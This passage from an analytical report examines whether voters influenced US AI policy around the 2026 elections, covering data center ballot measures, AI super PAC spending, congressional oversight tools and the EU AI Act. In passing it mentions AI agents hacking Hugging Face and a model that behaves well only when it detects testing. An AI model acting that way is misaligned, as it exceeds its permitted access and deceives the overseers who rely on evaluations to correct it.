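| Congress passes no preemption law, 2026 | Bill under revision | Probably yes | Low, perhaps rising from September | Democratic opposition; difficulty of passing any bill |
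| FTC investigates Anthropic and OpenAI, from summer 2026 | Open when last reported, in late October | Probably yes | Low at the start | Safety incidents; the agency's ordinary duties; politics inside the administration |

Both times policy in Congress matched public opinion, it was because Congress didn't act. Most people opposed preemption, and it failed in 2025 and 2026. Most people also wanted binding federal safety rules, but Congress didn't pass those either. Research on responsiveness would predict this pattern, because a majority that opposes a change gets its way if any one of the many obstacles to passing a law blocks it. The result might have been the same even if public opinion had no influence in Congress.

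### States and Washington

States did more of what majorities wanted. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, counts three states with laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. All three require companies to disclose how they manage risks and to report incidents.

Party control and determined sponsors explain why three states passed safety laws better than local opinion does. Democrats controlled the government in all three, and the sponsors in California and New York kept working on the subject after losing the first round. Support for safety rules is high among Republicans as well as Democrats, so opinion probably varies much less between states than the laws do. If these laws passed because state governments are closer to the people, more than three states would probably have them. Some other states may also have held back because a California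 law already covers most of the leading developers, and a few may have feared the Justice Department.

A state bill also needs fewer people to agree. Wiener had to win over one governor and two chambers that his own party controlled. A federal bill has to get through committees in both chambers, get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto, which gives an industry more places to stop it. But a governor who wants changes can be almost as large an obstacle as Congress, as the sponsors in California and New York both found.

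### What would count as evidence of influence?

Legislators' own accounts would help, but only if giving them went against the legislators' interests, because politicians like to say that they listened to voters. Trahan wrote after the election that voters want AI rules and that Democrats are ready to write them, but a Democrat sponsoring an AI bill would say that anyway. Internal memos showing that Newsom's or Hochul's office weighed the polls before a decision would be far more convincing, as would a legislator's admission that she disliked a bill but voted for it because her constituents wanted it.

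Timing is less useful here than for defense spending, because opinion on AI rules was lopsided from the start and changed slowly. The surge of attention in September 2026 offers a better test. Researchers could look for members of Congress who opposed safety rules in the summer and supported them by October, then check whether those members had close races and whether they kept their new position once attention faded. Senators who were working on a bill before Coxon's post would not count.

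Votes on AI bills could also be evidence of public opinion's influence if they varied with opinion in each legislator's district. A 99 to 1 Senate vote can't show this, since senators from every kind of state voted the same way. Votes in California's legislature might, but nobody seems to have compared them with local opinion on AI.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence. In 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators voted more in line with their constituents than the others did. A pollster could repeat this before a state legislature votes on a frontier AI bill, to test whether legislators ignore majority opinion on AI partly because they don't know what it is, and not just because they don't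 fear it.

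## What did the 2026 US elections tell the government about AI?

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. They gained nine Senate seats, giving their caucus 56 of 100 from January. Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026) reported the House count as of November 22, and later results raised it to at least 260 of 435 seats, the largest majority for either party in more than 30 years.

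Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, including three in states where companies are building many data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat the incumbent, Greg Abbott, by 53% to 46%. Amy Acton beat Vivek Ramaswamy in Ohio by 53% to 44%, and Keisha Lance Bottoms beat Rick Jackson in Georgia by 54% to 46%. All three winners had promised a moratorium on new data centers, according to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026).

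The election therefore changed who will make AI policy in Washington and in several large states. It is much less clear whether voters were also telling the winners what to do about AI, because they could not vote on federal AI policy separately from prices, war or the president.

### Forty of 41 local measures

Some voters did get to vote on data centers as a separate question. Counts of successful limits in news reports range from "over 30" to 40. The best count comes from the election site Ballotpedia. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists 41 local measures and finds that voters favored limits in 40. Lower counts may leave out places where people blocked data centers by voting no.

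| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
| Approved a partial ban, for example on large sites only | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Approved an advisory statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
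| Rejected an advisory statement in favor of them | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps toward building one | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |

The 13 rejections are useful evidence because a habit of agreeing with survey questions can't explain why voters voted against data centers as readily as they voted for limits. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments. The requirement covered more than data centers, so even that vote may not have been in favor of them.

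These places are not a representative sample of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, and a question tends to reach the ballot where residents are already angry or a company already plans to build. But opposition in Ohio extends well beyond those towns. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

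The reasons people gave were mostly local. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution. Mansoor also found anger at the power of technology billionaires. Fear of losing control of AI isn't on any of these lists, although some voters may have had it in mind.

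### Where the AI money went

Reports on election spending often combined AI with cryptocurrency, another industry that wanted friendly regulators. Together, their super PACs spent $250 million. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts crypto's share at $170 million. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). They spent most of it before November (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

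The distinction matters most in Ohio's Senate race, where Sherrod Brown campaigned hard against data centers and won despite $64 million in spending against him. That money came from crypto, so his win is weaker evidence of a defeat for the AI industry than it appears.

Two networks did most of the AI-related election spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections, but Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million himself. Meta set up separate committees for state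 races, so a total for House and Senate races doesn't include their spending.

The two networks put $50.7 million into primaries. More than $20 million of it went to the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future a nominee who opposed regulation.

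After that, the networks grew cautious. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception. Estimates of the AI money behind the Republican, Darline Graham, range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, partly because some counts include her primary runoff or stop at an earlier date. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives $4.5 million, over three times what pro-AI groups had spent on any other candidate. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

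The table shows AI-related spending in that race and eight others that White (2026) classifies as competitive in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the money went to primaries.

| Race | AI-related spending | Winner in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against the Republican; You Can Push Back, $977,000 for the Democrat | Democrat |
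| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for the Republican; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Democrat |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
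| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for the Republican | Republican |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Kansas, Senate | AI groups, $81,000 for the Republican | Democrat |

Republicans lost eight of the nine races. Groups that backed them mostly failed and groups that opposed them succeeded, whatever they wanted from AI policy. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, and Public First lost in Alabama. Pro-AI spending may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews something to attack, but that effect is hard to isolate in a year when Democrats also won Kansas and Mississippi.

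### How the two sides kept score

Stan reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That describes South Carolina well enough, but it leaves out that Public First made the largest losing bet of the year in New York.

Some people close to the industry had already conceded that its political spending was having little effect. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was clearly not working. Leading the Future can still point to the many winners it backed in safe seats. The crypto network Fairshake made a similar case for itself, citing 86 winners in 93 races. But by White's count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored and only 10 of 18 competitive races.

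A lobby can still benefit from backing sure winners, because a member of Congress may remember who helped. It can also benefit from punishing a candidate who loses. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one aim of the industry's super PACs. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might hesitate to sponsor such a bill, even though New York voters chose another supporter of AI safety.

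Voters would have learned little about AI policy from these campaigns. Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that both networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject of AI. Voters who reacted to the ads were therefore mostly reacting to other subjects.

### How much a vote can convey

A vote in a two-way race has only two possible values, which limits what anyone can learn from it. Information theory measures this in bits. If one candidate has probability *p* of getting the vote, the information in the choice is:

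H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information is highest, at one bit, when both choices are equally likely. It falls to 0.47 bits when one choice has a 90% chance and to 0.08 bits when it has a 99% chance. The formula also applies to which candidate wins a seat, so a super PAC's victories in safe seats are weak evidence of its power.

A choice between two candidates conveys a single bit, which has to cover every issue. If a campaign has ten issues with two sides each, a voter can hold any of 1,024 combinations of views, and identifying which one takes ten bits.

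A vote between two candidates provides at most one bit of information, and very little of it may concern AI. Suppose half of voters want strict AI rules, and 52% of them vote for the Democrat, compared with 48% of everyone else. Learning how one person voted then provides about 0.001 bits of information about her view on AI. If the same people voted on a ballot measure about strict AI rules, and 95% voted in line with their views, each vote would provide about 0.7 bits, roughly 600 times as much.

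Election officials publish vote totals as well as winners, so the government can tell a landslide from a narrow win. But the totals don't show which issues moved voters. Hinojosa's seven-point margin in Texas would look the same whether data centers or grocery prices had produced it. To tell which, the government needs other evidence, such as exit polls. In those polls, many voters said data centers were a factor in their vote, but few called them their top issue.

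An election result may carry no information about an issue even when voters have had a large influence on it. David Crowley, the Democrat who won Wisconsin's governorship, at first opposed any moratorium on data centers. He came to support one during the campaign under pressure from his Republican opponent, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Once both candidates were competing to sound tough on data centers, voters were likely to get a tougher policy whoever won, so the result could not have shown that they wanted one. Crowley's shift is an example of the anticipation that Stimson and colleagues described.

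Ballot measures show what people want done about a site but not why. A farmer worried about his well and a programmer worried about superintelligence can vote for the same ban. Measures can also bundle several things. Bonatesta reports that one in Grove City, Ohio, makes developers get voters' approval for any project that exceeds 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day, and also sets standards for a project's impact on the community.

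### An AI mandate, or a vote on prices and the president?

Some journalists saw the election as a verdict on AI, or at least on data centers. Mansoor wrote that the data center buildout had suffered a "resounding defeat" at every level of government. Chow (2026) argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers contributed to Democratic victories.

ABC News reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and that Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat elected as Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, said his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his win because ranchers feared for their water.

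Shakeel Hashim, who writes for Transformer, disagrees. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, but that the election results will determine what happens to AI.

Hashim's reading fits the evidence better. Two days after the election, Democrats had gained seats in 54 state legislative chambers across 33 states, while Republicans had gained in none. A swing that broad points more to a national cause, such as inflation or Trump's unpopularity, than to plans for particular sites. Tucker may be right that ranchers cared about water, but Democrats also won the governorship and a Senate seat in Texas, so he might well have won without the pledge.

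The winning governors' positions are also inconclusive. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to data centers, found that 32 of the 34 supported stronger regulation or restrictions. Democrats won only 24 governorships, so at least eight of the 32 must be Republicans. Since winners from both parties took this position, it can't explain why one party did so much better than the other.

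The strongest case for a mandate on AI safety itself is probably Abdul El-Sayed's win in Michigan's Senate race. He wanted a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, and he called AI the most important issue heading into Election Day, though he tied it to jobs and affordability. But Democrats already held that seat, and they gained others in much more Republican states. His win shows that a candidate can propose banning superintelligence and still be elected in a competitive state. To show that the proposal gained him votes, researchers would have to compare him with similar Democrats who said little about AI.

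### How politicians come to believe in mandates

Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, argued in *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990) that an election result alone can't show which policies voters wanted. Politicians claim mandates anyway, and other politicians sometimes act on those claims.

Winners have a personal reason to believe that voters chose them for their policies. John Kingdon interviewed Wisconsin candidates after the 1964 election for *Candidates for Office* (1968). Winners tended to think voters were well informed and cared about issues, while losers were more likely to blame party loyalty and voters' ignorance. Tucker's explanation of his own victory and the prominence of AI in some Democrats' victory speeches both fit this pattern.

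Belief in a mandate can then spread beyond the winners. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson studied the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, after which press and politicians largely agreed that voters had sent a message. Members of Congress then voted more in line with that message than they usually would, before drifting back to their old patterns. The belief came from large, unexpected victories and how observers interpreted them, and it didn't require good evidence of what voters had wanted.

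The 2026 election result was large and unexpected. In early December it was still unclear whether politicians would agree on a story about AI, but some companies and investors were acting as if voters had sent a message about data centers. The day after the vote, Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoriums that might affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity, Hashim reports. The next day, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds.

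If politicians come to believe that voters gave them a mandate on AI, they may therefore think it is about data centers. After his victory, Crowley's ideas included making developers disclose their water and energy use, requiring community support for projects, and protecting customers from higher electricity costs. None of these would regulate AI models. Supporters of the frontier safety bills planned for 2027 can claim that voters wanted those too, but the earlier cases suggest that such claims quickly lose influence.

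### Is a vote against data centers a vote for AI safety?

A local building ban enforces some limits directly and leaves most of those that matter for frontier AI untouched.

| Safety constraint | Effect of one town's ban |
|---|---|
| Data centers must not overload local water and power supplies | Direct |
| Companies must test frontier models before release | None |
| Someone must be able to shut down a dangerous model | None |
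| Outsiders must not be able to steal a model | None, unless the company builds somewhere less secure instead |
| Companies must report serious incidents | None |
| AI capabilities must not outrun safety research | Very small, because companies can build elsewhere |

The last row could change if bans became common. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. The largest AI sites use around a gigawatt, 40 times that limit, so nobody could build one in those towns. State moratoriums would matter far more. If Goldman Sachs is right about the 45%, moratoriums could slow the growth of computing power, which California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't limit.

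Slower data center construction might still do little for safety. Ohio already has more than 200 working data centers, and companies can fit newer chips in existing buildings or move projects abroad. A company short of computing power could ration customers' use and keep training larger models. Even a real slowdown would only give researchers and regulators more time, which helps if they use it to make AI safer. The moratoriums that Maine's voters approved last six months.

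Governments could use their control over data center construction to demand more of AI companies. A company that wants a permit or a tax break has a reason to accept conditions, and Perry, Ohio, now requires financial guarantees from developers who seek certain tax incentives for very large data centers. As Bonatesta describes them, none of the measures makes approval depend on how a company tests or secures its models. A village council could hardly judge a safety evaluation, but a state could require an independent one before letting a frontier developer build a data center.

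## Can legislatures steer the executive on AI?

From January 2027, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, while President Trump will still run the agencies that carry out federal AI policy. To act on frontier models, the new majority will have to work through officials who answer to him or find a way around them. Congress has six main means of control: laws, funding, confirmation of officials, hearings backed by subpoenas, required reports, and expiry dates. Some of these work without the president's cooperation, but most of the strongest require it.

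### Laws and money

A law can require an agency to act or merely allow it to. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The House passed the bill 409 to 2.

Bills on frontier AI tend to leave more to the executive. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a Democrat and a Republican in the House worked on the AI Kill Switch Act, as Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, and would let three senior officials step in if a system was causing harm. But officials can choose not to use such a power, and a president who dislikes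 mandatory rules may well appoint people who would make that choice.

Congress can reduce this problem by giving powers to people outside the administration. The FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)), would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and let state attorneys general who opt in enforce them alongside the U.S. attorney general (Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). A developer that broke one rule for a year could owe up to $365 million even if the Justice Department did not act. But the bill would give its emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire.

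Congress's power over spending gives it the most control over things the president wants to do. In June 2026, Trump issued an order to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that would evaluate frontier models. The office needed Congress to approve its funding, and a bipartisan draft bill would provide $300 million over three years, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*.

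It is harder to use money to make a president do something he opposes. In 2025, the Trump administration withheld funds Congress had approved for several programs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that some of these decisions broke the law. The administration could also withhold funds from an AI inspectorate that Trump didn't want. Congress can refuse to fund the government until it gets its way, but a shutdown hurts the public, and the 43-day one in autumn 2025 made legislators of both parties nervous about another.

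### Officials and witnesses

The Senate can reject the president's nominees by a simple majority. In March 2025 it confirmed Michael Kratsios as director of the White House science office by 74 votes to 25, and four months later he was one of three officials who signed the AI Action Plan. From January, Democratic senators could require a nominee for a similar job to promise to support independent testing before being confirmed. However, David Sacks, who led much of Trump's AI policy in 2025, held a White House post that needs no confirmation, and acting officials can fill many vacant jobs for months without it.

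Hearings can expose what an agency knew and failed to act on. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Huang said he believed that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that his company had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said a main question was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

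A Republican senator demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what officials had told the company (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Republican-led committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

A subpoena works better on a company than on the administration. If an official defies one, Congress can ask for a prosecution, but the Justice Department, which the president controls, decides whether to bring one. Congress can also sue, but that may take years.

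### Reports and expiry dates

Congress often makes agencies report on their work. The defense bill that Trump signed in December 2025 told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI, including systems that match people across most tasks, and to report by the end of January 2027. That report should arrive as the new majority is choosing its priorities. The usual weakness of such reports is that agencies describe their own work and face few consequences if a report is late or vague. The FRONTIER Act would instead have GAO report every year on whether the private organizations that evaluate AI companies are independent of the industry.

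Most laws stay in force until someone gathers the votes to repeal them, but a law with an expiry date lapses unless someone gathers the votes to renew it. This can go wrong, as it did when a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expired on September 30, 2025, and stayed lapsed for six weeks because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that a long-term renewal was still stalled.

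Under the June draft from Trahan and Obernolte, the block on state laws and two sections on frontier AI would have expired after three years (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). If Congress had then deadlocked over renewing them, states would have regained their powers, but companies would have been freed from some federal duties. Safety campaigners should therefore want expiry dates on preemption of state laws and on exemptions, but be wary of them on safety rules.

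### The Congress of January 2027

Every bill still pending dies when the old Congress ends, so sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will have to start again. Democrats have announced or suggested several plans for AI:

| Plan | Who backs it | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts test leading models against safety standards | Lori Trahan | Claims Journal |
| Companies can be liable when their AI systems act harmfully | Lori Trahan | Claims Journal |
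| Protection for consumers from data centers' power costs | Chuck Schumer | Claims Journal |
| An independent agency to regulate AI | Abdul El-Sayed | Claims Journal |
| A possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves without people | John Hickenlooper | His letter of November 19 |
| A possible Senate select committee on AI | John Hickenlooper | His letter of November 19 |

Most of these come from Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The last two are in a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) to Schumer and Senator Chris Van Hollen about the contest for majority leader. Democrats disagree on how far to go. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split between members who wanted a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping rules. In late November, Senator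 Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development.

Only the select committee could exist without Trump's signature. The next table assumes that every member votes and that Democrats, with 260 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, stay united. Most bills need 60 senators because a smaller majority can't end debate.

| Action | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
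| Subpoena a witness | Majority of a committee | None |
| Reject a nominee | 51 senators | None |
| Pass a bill | 218 representatives, 60 senators | 4 senators |
| Override a veto | 290 representatives, 67 senators | 30 representatives, 11 senators |

Overriding a veto would be harder in the Senate, where Democrats would need votes from a quarter of Republicans, compared with about a sixth in the House.

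Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defense bill in the last weeks of his first term, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. But legislators who vote for a bill often won't vote for it again once the president has rejected it. In January 2026, the House tried to override Trump's veto of a bill on a Colorado water pipeline, which had passed without a recorded vote. The attempt fell short at 248 to 177 because most Republicans sided with Trump. The 99 to 1 Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws is therefore a poor guide to how senators would vote on an override.

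Trump has promised to veto freely. Lotz (2026), in *The new battle for Congress*, describes a red "VETO" hat on his desk two days after the election. He might still let a popular bill become law by leaving it unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session. Democrats could attach AI rules to a defense or spending bill that he can't easily reject. They could also offer to support the national standard Trump wants, which would override state AI laws and can't pass the new Congress without Democratic votes. That trade looks like the likeliest way to get his signature on mandatory testing, but many Democrats would hate overriding state laws.

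A veto could help voters even if the legislature did not override it. In 2026, most people saw no difference between the parties on AI, and a vetoed bill on AI testing would give them a difference to judge in the 2028 election.

The new House majority can also investigate. In October, Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which AI tools took actions their designers hadn't intended. As members of the minority, they couldn't compel answers, but if they become committee chairs in January, they can subpoena the companies for the same information.

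### Police patrols and fire alarms

Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways of watching the executive in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). In police-patrol oversight, legislators and their staff examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, by reading files, commissioning studies or visiting sites. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and ways to object, then waits for complaints.

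McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators were right to prefer alarms. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time checking work that turns out to be fine, and voters give them no credit for it. An alarm leads them to a problem that somebody cares about, and the people who complain do most of the work of finding it. Routine inspection didn't disappear, however. Joel Aberbach found in *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990) that oversight rose from about 8% of committees' meeting days in 1961 to about 25% in 1983.

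Oversight that relies on complaints works when someone suffers a harm, notices it and knows whom to blame. Victims of fake intimate images met all three conditions, and Congress passed a law. But nobody outside a company is likely to notice that it skipped a safety test, or that a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested. If a practice has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year, there is about a 60% chance that ten years will pass without one. Legislators who rely on complaints would spend those years believing the practice was safe.

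Employees are the best source of warnings about harms that nobody has felt yet. On November 24, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Several senators demanded action within about a day (Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*). But this warning depended on reporters finding people willing to talk. The June draft would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations, while the advocacy group ARI complains that the FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

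Senator Mark Kelly responded to the Axios story by calling for independent examiners inside the companies, a form of police-patrol oversight. Regulators already station inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Examiners at an AI company could inspect unreleased models before anyone was hurt, but they would need to understand the models, and Congress would need people who understood their reports.

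### Technical advice

Congress once had its own source of such people, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. The OTA wrote about 750 reports on subjects from missile defense to genetic testing. In 1995 a new Republican majority ended its funding, about $22 million a year, as part of a drive to shrink Congress. The same drive cut House committee staff by around a third.

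OTA had 143 permanent staff when it closed, less than half the number of lobbyists that six AI and technology companies were paying in mid-2026. Those lobbyists also work on taxes, copyright and many other issues, but a legislator who wants a quick explanation of a frontier model can get one much more easily from industry than from anyone who works for Congress. The science and technology team that GAO set up in 2019 fills part of the gap.

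Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would help less than its supporters hope, because many of its studies took well over a year, and a frontier model can be out of date by then. Better information may also fail to get legislators' attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff (2023) emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI policy and found that stories engaged them about as well as expert information did.

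Congress needs more expertise than it used to, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Before then, Congress could write "unsafe model" into a law and leave the details to a regulator. It can still delegate, but it has to say more clearly what it is delegating.

### Secrets

Some of what legislators need to know is classified. Giella reports that after outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN in November, intelligence officials investigated and concluded that no cyberattack had caused them. The officials may well be right, but most members of Congress could not check.

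Classified briefings are less useful than they seem, because members can't repeat what they hear and few of their aides have the clearance to analyze it. A senator who learned in a briefing that a model was dangerous could vote accordingly, but she couldn't tell voters why. Secrecy therefore keeps voters from judging how Congress acts on the information it receives.

OTA showed that outsiders can sometimes overcome this. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified material, wrote an unclassified paper for OTA on President Reagan's plan for missile defense in space. He concluded that a near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper, but OTA had other experts review it and stood by it.

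AI companies hold the other secrets. They can claim test results or training methods as trade secrets, and perhaps no agency has a copy for Congress to request. A subpoena also can't produce information that nobody has collected, and even the companies don't know everything that matters. Huang told senators that Nvidia struggled to identify the final users of its chips because intermediaries had bought them.

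### Do legislators know what voters want?

Legislators also need to know what their constituents think. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American politicians to estimate their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians from both parties thought the public was more conservative than it was, and Republicans made the largest errors. In an early version of the paper, based on a 2012 survey, conservative politicians overestimated support for conservative positions by more than 20 percentage points on average. One possible reason is that conservative citizens contacted them more often.

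Congressional aides also misjudge what their constituents want. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior aides for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019). About nine in ten Americans supported background checks for gun sales, but 92% of the aides underestimated support in their own state or district. The sample was only about 100, and aides who had more contact with business groups tended to make larger errors. Jean-Benoit Pilet, Lior Sheffer and colleagues later interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that most of them also overestimated how conservative voters were.

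These findings don't show which way politicians will err on AI, an issue on which left and right often agree. A study of unelected elites may be a better guide. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira found in *The People Think What I Think* (2024) that lobbyists, civil servants and journalists tended to assume the public shared their own views. If legislators do the same, members excited about AI will underestimate support for strict rules, and members who fear it will overestimate how many voters share their reasons.

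Giving politicians accurate polling doesn't always help. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) offered 2,346 legislators a website showing their constituents' opinions on many issues. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterward. By contrast, legislators in Butler and Nickerson's New Mexico experiment did respond to local poll results. Those results concerned a single proposal they were about to vote on, which probably made them harder to ignore.

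Researchers don't seem to have asked legislators to estimate public support for AI safety rules. Punchbowl's April survey asked aides how much AI would matter to voters, not which policies voters wanted. Individual politicians' statements suggest that their understanding of voters is mixed. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, told Axios in November that voters hate AI because they fear losing control. Many voters do want human control, but people who voted against data centers mostly gave local reasons.

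Hickenlooper's letter matches the polls more closely. It attributes worries about jobs, energy bills and water to young people, families and farmers, and it attributes the warning of a catastrophe to AI experts. Other politicians may rely on figures from campaign groups, such as the Alliance for Secure AI's finding that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Far fewer people counted AI among their main voting issues in AP-NORC's October poll, so a senator relying on the 81% could badly overestimate how many people would notice if she broke a promise on AI.

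## Do voters have more influence on AI policy outside the United States?

American voters who want binding rules on frontier AI have to overcome a possible presidential veto and a Senate where most bills need 60 votes. Many democracies have fewer obstacles. Britain is the best test of whether these obstacles are the main reason Congress has passed no such rules, because a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law within months. The British government promised a law on frontier AI in 2024 but had not introduced one by December 2026. The European Union has had binding rules since 2025, even though its laws take years and its voters are further from the people who write them.

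### The EU's AI Act

EU citizens elect the European Parliament every five years, and ministers from their national governments sit in the Council. Both must approve a law, but only the European Commission, whose members voters don't elect directly, can formally propose one. Since the first European elections in 1979, political scientists have found that people mostly use them to reward or punish national parties, so the results are probably an even weaker measure of voters' views on AI than American election results are.

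The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for a code of conduct instead of binding duties on these models. The Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties and mostly got them. So the chapter that matters most for frontier safety survived because of the Parliament, whose elections few people follow closely. It survived against the wishes of the three largest national governments, which had more to fear from voters.

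The Act applies in stages, and a 2026 law called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed some of the dates.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the worst uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| New bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | None | December 2026 |
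| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The last rules will therefore take effect more than seven years after the Commission proposed them.

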